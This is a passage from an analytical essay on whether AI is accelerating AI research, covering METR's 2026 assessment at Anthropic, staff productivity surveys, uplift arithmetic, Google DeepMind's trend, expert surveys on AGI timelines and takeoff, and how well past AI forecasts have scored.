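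The slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of newer tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and better AI, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the experiment will underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Becker and colleagues concluded that the new data were an unreliable signal. METR also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, whose average uplift was around twofold, but this figure was also self-reported.

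People can also use staff surveys to argue that AI does little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of employees who used the model. In May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of it automating any key field. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can do all of it.

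### Anthropic's figures about itself

Anthropic polled its staff again in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 employees on research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, though the developers' error came partly from inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic.

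It's also unclear what "four times as much" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test. The company would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee do everything four times faster without AI, including thinking and meetings. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. An engineer who codes four times faster but spends as long in meetings as before would fall well short.

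Other figures from Anthropic come from records instead of opinions. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

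Three of Anthropic's tests show which parts of research AI does well:

- **Speeding up a fixed program.** Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- **Running a whole project.** Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, however, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.
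- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had gone off on a detour, and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

The first two tests have a clear score and show very large gains. The third comes closest to measuring research judgement, and its gains are much smaller. It also favours the AI, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement.

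Kwa (2026) tried to convert the eightfold increase in code into labour uplift. Kwa is a METR researcher and writes that some colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. If AI helps only with code, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The estimate hardly changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they were harder to substitute, for example, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so AI would have had to speed up coding by far more than eightfold to produce eight times as much code.

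The estimate is more sensitive to how much the extra code is worth. When METR's trial developers could use AI, they wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code per issue, though with only ten developers the 95% interval ran from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for that, and for AI helping more with unimportant code, lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also use AI to write low-value code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Weighing these factors, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5.

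Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55, with computing power accounting for the rest. A labour uplift of 2.83 would then make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. A labour uplift above 2 is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling in the pace of progress.

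### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first outside measurement of its kind at a frontier company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

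METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The measurement behind this is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Progress since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
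| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 |

The range in the third row matters more than the confidence interval, because it reflects choices that more data of the same kind would not settle. A speedup of 1.1 means about five weeks of extra progress over the past year, while 2.9 means almost two extra years of progress.

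METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals distorts the comparison. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written before METR's assessment, raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks and so inflates its index.

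Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place them on the trend by the date when most employees got access. Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady rate of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the internal models rule this out. The internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. METR worked from records of the unreleased models and did not ask to try them.

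#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. If that and the 1.9 estimate are both right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Using the 1.4 estimate from all developers instead, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, including the possibility that Anthropic trained much larger models. But hiring, better data or a few lucky discoveries could also have contributed, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably did contribute in late 2025. The 80% refers to the acceleration as of October 2026, not the whole year.

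METR's reasons for the guess are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz may be right to infer that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it.

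According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That is a reason to trust METR's judgement, because people are less likely to read a result into the data if they didn't expect it. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future by criticising the redactions. During the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

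#### Anthropic's threshold

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

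Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The index alone can't show whether the company is above or below 2, because its uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3.

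### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If compute and algorithmic efficiency used to grow at rates c and s, and effective compute now grows twice as fast, then efficiency must now grow at 2(c + s) − c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

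A multiple of 2.5 to 3 assumes that capability follows effective compute and that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth. If they supplied only 40%, the multiple would be 3.5.

**Step 2: from algorithms to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't supply it. Cotra assumes that research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, so labour has to speed up by the square of the required acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.

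The assumptions are that labour and computing power matter equally, and that a large enough increase in labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. The next table shows how much the first assumption matters.

| Power to which labour is raised | Uplift if algorithms must improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
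| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.33 (labour's share of research spending, by Ho and Whitfill's estimate) | 8 | 16 | 27 |

**Step 3: from the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and growth in computing power used to offset the rising difficulty, but hiring hasn't sped up enough to offset it at the new pace, so the uplift from AI must keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that several months of this have raised the uplift to about 10.

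The final figure assumes that ideas get harder to find at a rate that depends on how many ideas people have already found, and that the faster pace has lasted long enough for this to matter. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain and thinks a substantially higher or lower one is plausible.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 in this sense to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such an uplift by hiring any number of people.

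Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. That is close to 10, but METR's trial showed that such reports can be far off, so the match is weaker support than it seems. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter, 2.5, is far below 10. It covers only help with code, and AI has improved since then, but a fourfold rise in a few months would be remarkable.

Most of the gap disappears if one starts from a smaller acceleration. If one uses the figure of 1.4 from all developers, attributes 80% of the extra progress to AI, and applies the first two steps, the required uplift is between 2.2 and 2.7, about the same as Kwa's. Starting from 1.9 instead gives about 4 to 6. Cotra's arithmetic is sound, but squaring magnifies any error in the starting number, so her result can't be more reliable than METR's estimate of the acceleration and its cause.

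### What it implies for timelines and for an explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he thought, because AI already speeds up research more, and is improving at it faster, than he had expected. He treats this as a separate conclusion from whether an intelligence explosion is likelier once full automation comes. Other forecasters also moved their dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

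For the second conclusion, Davidson asks whether the feedback loop could accelerate with no growth in computing power, and divides it into three stages:

1. **Better AI supplies more research labour.** METR's figures imply that labour grew a great deal while the index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
2. **More labour produces more total research effort.** This is where a shortage of computing power for experiments would appear. Progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra computing power. Davidson changes his mind only slightly here, because he finds a milder limit more plausible, one that stops the speed-up at several times today's pace.
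3. **More research effort produces better AI.** Some of the recent progress came from factors other than AI, which suggests that each unit of effort achieved a bit more than expected.

Doubts about the 80% weaken the evidence for stage 1 but strengthen the evidence for stage 3. If AI didn't cause the acceleration, and neither hiring nor experiment compute grew much faster, the most likely explanation is that research effort is more productive than people had thought.

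Stage 2 is the least tested. Cotra's first step requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That would be impossible if a shortage of computing power capped research effort at double its old level, as in Whitfill and Wu's model with σ = 0.5. So if the doubling is real and due to AI, the cap must be higher than double, but it could still be four or five times the old level and stop an explosion early. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottlenecks holding back progress. Davidson gives this only a little weight, since METR isn't confident and Anthropic redacted the analysis. He also points out that many new algorithms may only work at larger scale, in which case software progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. No company has tested that, since all of them keep adding computing power.

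Davidson calls the overall evidence for an intelligence explosion moderate and thinks one may or may not happen. This seems about right, because an acceleration at today's level of automation shows that the feedback loop exists and that AI helps a lot, but his second and third stages could both weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind's findings differ from what METR found at another company. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed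 a person to steer them or contribute.

AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only one of them measured an acceleration. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a popular but poor indicator of how much AI speeds up research, probably because typing code was never the slowest part of the work.

It is harder to tell which company is the exception. Anthropic may use its models more effectively for research. It may also have started from an unusually slow period, which METR gives as one reason its estimate could be too high. The two companies use different indices, and no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of Google DeepMind. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with progress having sped up across the industry, but by less than at Anthropic.

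Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, has since sounded more like Anthropic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been referring to newer results than the October report covered. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If research gets harder every year, progress slows unless research effort grows, so AI could be supplying much of the extra effort that keeps the trend steady. An index can show whether progress is faster than before, but not whether it is faster than it would have been without AI. The October report is still the better evidence on speed because it includes a measurement, which the interview remark lacks.

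### One change of slope

METR's main estimate compares the slope before October 2025 with the slope after it, and one year at a higher rate isn't enough to show that the slope will keep rising. One doubling is also consistent with a feedback loop that is still too weak to sustain itself, which is what Naam estimated in September.

Cotra writes in her post's subtitle that naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year" if acceleration compounds. In her second step, doubling the pace of progress again would require algorithms to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as they originally did, and labour uplift to reach between 30 and 49. That is about five times the uplift required for the first doubling, without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in March and about 12 by early November. If those reports were accurate and the trend continued,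 a further fivefold rise would take about a year. Her extrapolation is not absurd, but it depends on self-reports, on rapid growth continuing, and on computing power for experiments not becoming the limit first.

METR's estimate covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR is uncertain how it relates to less clearly defined work. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Deciding which experiments should get scarce computing power is less clearly defined work. If AI improves at well-specified tasks twice as fast as before but at that kind of judgement only at the old rate, people will do a growing share of the work that limits overall progress, and the acceleration will level off.

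Benchmarks will help less in settling this, because Anthropic's models already score near the top of many of them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, instead reports the company's pretraining loss over time. OpenAI's chief scientist had published the same kind of record in November. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't depend on how a company trains for benchmark tasks. If this loss started to fall faster while the computing power used for pretraining kept growing at the same rate, that would be good evidence that algorithms were improving faster, but only for pretraining.

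Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams. A second assessment after another year could show whether the slope had risen again, stayed at the new rate or fallen back.

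## What expert surveys ask, and how well forecasts have done

Surveys of AI researchers produce headline dates for human-level AI, such as 2047. Each date depends on who received the questions, how many replied, what event they were asked to forecast, and how thousands of answers were combined into one year.

### Who answered

By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. The best known is by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran it in 2012 and 2013 and published it in 2014 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They contacted 549 people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, two conferences on AGI, the Greek AI association and a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and 170 answered. Müller and Bostrom asked them when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers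 were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

About two-thirds of the 170 respondents had attended one of the conferences, so they had already chosen to spend time on the subject. About 10% of the Greek association's members replied, compared with 65% of people from the AGI conferences. Twenty-nine of the most-cited researchers answered, and their median was 2050, ten years later than the median for the whole sample.

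AI Impacts reduced this problem by writing to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever they worked on. It has run its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions are nearly identical each time, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers can show whether opinion has changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016.

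| Year | Number who answered | Response rate | 50% chance that machines do every task better | 50% chance that machines do every occupation better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

About six in seven of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part. That is normal for a large survey of specialists, but the results would be misleading if people who expect AGI soon were more willing to answer. AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the content in advance. It also compared those who answered with those who didn't, and found no differences large enough to matter much.

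Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It also means that most of these AI experts were giving a fairly quick opinion on a question outside their own research. In all three rounds, researchers who got their undergraduate degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people significantly sooner than those who got theirs in North America.

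### How wording moves the date

The last two columns of the table come from two questions that look equivalent. The first is when unaided machines will be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second is when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. Both are about when this becomes feasible, whether or not anybody uses such machines. In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded sixty years in every round. The dates should be about the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should also be better at every occupation.

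Grace and colleagues don't know why the two versions of the question got such different answers. Respondents who got the version about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the others were not. Those who got the version about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs that are hard to automate may well have led them to give later dates. The gap means that people can quote 2047 to suggest that experts expect AGI within a working lifetime, or 2116 to suggest that experts think it is remote. The two versions differ less at the early end of the forecasts, where respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

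A smaller change in the wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach a fixed probability, such as 50%, and the other half estimated the probability within a fixed number of years, such as 20. For machines that do every task better, the first group's answers reached 50% at 17 years and the second group's at 34. The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

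The published year also depends on how AI Impacts combined the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. The result need not match the view of a typical respondent. Suppose 40% of respondents are certain that the machines will exist by 2035, and the other 60% think there is a 10% chance. The average for 2035 is 46%, so the published curve could pass 50% soon afterwards, although most respondents thought the machines were unlikely to exist by 2035.

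Some answers vary less with wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods notes that four differently worded questions about human extinction or something similar all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But all four asked for a percentage, and estimates can change with how a question is presented. In an earlier experiment, members of the public gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events with their odds. A team at University College London used an open question instead, asking more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the results suggest most are not concerned about an existential threat. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because somebody can give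 extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation.

### Did a majority ever expect a fast takeoff?

Both Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts asked separately what would happen after human-level AI. The medians have hardly changed in a decade.

| Event after human-level AI | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence (asked in 2012–13) | 10% | 75% |
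| AI vastly better than people at all professions (2016) | 10% | 50% |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions (2022 and 2023) | 10% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide (2016, 2022 and 2023) | 20% | 80% |

A median of 10% means at least half of respondents gave 10% or less. A fast takeoff, which lasts a year at most, would fit well inside the two-year window, so most respondents in each of these rounds thought it unlikely. Most did expect AI to be far beyond people within thirty years of matching them, which is compatible with a slow takeoff.

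AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In that argument, AI does nearly all research and development, creating a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "even chance", which covered 41% to 60%.

This response is more favorable than the other answers would suggest. If the median chance of a dramatic speed-up is 20% after two years and 80% after thirty, a straight line between them gives about 26% after five. The two questions differ in detail, and some people may have judged the reasoning sound without expecting its conclusion to come true within the stated time. People also tend to find a claim more plausible when it comes with an argument, as it did in this question.

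Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, made a related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Several of the survey's questions tell respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. A conditional question is still appropriate for takeoff, which by definition follows human-level AI, but it would be a mistake to quote the answer as an unconditional forecast. Someone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive this century, but gives a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of it, would put the chance of both happening this century far below 10%.

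The starting point is a bigger problem. AI Impacts' two-year period starts only once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and such machines would already be well past human level in most respects. Takeoff in Tom Davidson's sense, which ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks, would be over by then. The survey would therefore count a researcher as a sceptic if they expected three years of frantic progress before that point and comparatively little afterwards.

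Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether their area of AI had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% said the first. Similar majorities said the second half in 2016 and 2022. These answers are impressions of acceleration rather than measurements, and respondents may remember recent work more easily.

The Institute for Security and Technology's recent survey, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. The respondents were not AI researchers and presumably got much of this view from people who work on AI, so their answers aren't independent support for it.

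### Surveys since 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of its field. Of 475 researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still cited this result in October 2026. The question didn't mention dates, although sceptics often use the result as evidence for long timelines. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI in five years, if somebody finds what current approaches lack. It's also unclear what counted as a current approach in early 2025, when companies had just begun to train reasoning models heavily with reinforcement learning. The survey is good evidence that most researchers thought scale alone wouldn't be enough, but it provides little evidence about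 when they expected AGI and none about their views on takeoff.

For their interview study, published in March 2026, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers directly about automating AI research. Twenty named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen of the transcripts include the view that automated research would make every other risk worse. A person can hold that view while giving an intelligence explosion a modest probability, so these figures don't show how many of the researchers expect one.

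The sample also leaned towards people with a stake in the question. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on topics like self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, though they also asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did, and those at the companies said "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. The interviews predate most measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

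In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "a real risk" that AI progress accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It also describes the size of the acceleration as hard to predict. Signatories could not give a probability or express doubt, and nobody knows how many colleagues read the statement and declined to sign. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of what company researchers expect than a survey with a tenth as many respondents and a known response rate. It does show that more than a thousand insiders take the possibility seriously enough to sign.

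In the newest survey of AI researchers, which appeared in the autumn, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. The newer survey asked what should be done, while the 2023 survey asked which pace would make respondents most hopeful, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure a change in opinion. Support for slowing down also doesn't show that respondents expect a fast takeoff. Someone who puts the chance of one at 10% may still want to slow down because the damage would be enormous.

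### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, set up a panel to avoid some of these weaknesses. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. Many of the questions have answers within a year or two, so the institute can check who was right. Because the same people return every month, changes in the answers reflect changes of mind.

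The experts disagree widely, and a median hides that disagreement. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

The panel's best-known result came from a badly designed question. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the chance experts gave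 the scenario itself, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated the figure in that form.

Those can be very different numbers. One forecaster may answer 23% because they are certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of panelists will pick "rapid". Another may give the same answer because they see a 23% chance that every panelist picks it and a 77% chance that none does. A forecaster who expects a share of 23% could put the chance that most of the panel picks "rapid" anywhere from zero to just under 46%. Panelists also choose only the closest match, so they could pick "rapid" even if the world doesn't meet all of that scenario's conditions.

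After criticism from several readers, including titotal, the institute corrected its report. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now presents the result as a prediction about what panelists will say. One forecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question too. The mistake is more worrying than the wording effects in AI Impacts' survey, because the institute specialises in this kind of work and still missed the error in its own review. It doesn't affect the panel's questions about benchmarks and revenue, whose answers can be checked against actual figures.

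### Older predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, was the first systematic attempt to judge predictions of human-level AI. They collected 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Predictions by experts and non-experts looked much alike, as did those that had already failed and those still open.

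A range of 15 to 25 years is suspiciously convenient, since it makes the subject exciting and protects the forecaster from embarrassment for most of a career. The 2023 survey's date of 2047, 24 years ahead, falls inside it. Armstrong and Sotala showed that the predictions disagreed with one another, so most had to be wrong, but they couldn't show whether those still open would prove too early or too late. Predicted dates have since moved closer. Wladawsky-Berger puts company leaders' dates for human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, one to four years after he was writing, which is too soon to protect them from embarrassment if they are wrong.

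### Scores on recent forecasts

Predictions about specific tests are much easier to score. In 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted AI progress and long-term risks. The superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 21% chance by 2050. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute again found that superforecasters and most experts had underestimated AI progress.

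Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached the same conclusion from 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the institute's panel. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |
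| Most of the panel | An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most of the panel | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The first row stands out because the median forecast of more than a thousand researchers in AI Impacts' fourth survey was off by 28 years on an event less than two years away. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

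Todd's forecasts for two other tests were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but still far too low. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a test as an equal amount of progress. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score should take about as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%, so a forecaster who adds only two points to the 10% will be far too low. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and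 his forecasts improved.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The errors were in forecasts of what AI can do and how much people pay for it.

Experts don't always underestimate AI either. Grace and colleagues compared answers about the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in both 2016 and 2023, and researchers' expected dates had moved later for 15 of them. If researchers revised their views because of what they had seen, AI progressed more slowly than they had expected on most of these tasks. But between 2022 and 2023 alone, expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks.

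### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and two reviews of their record seem to disagree. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were company leaders' predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human. The fourth was AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

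Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

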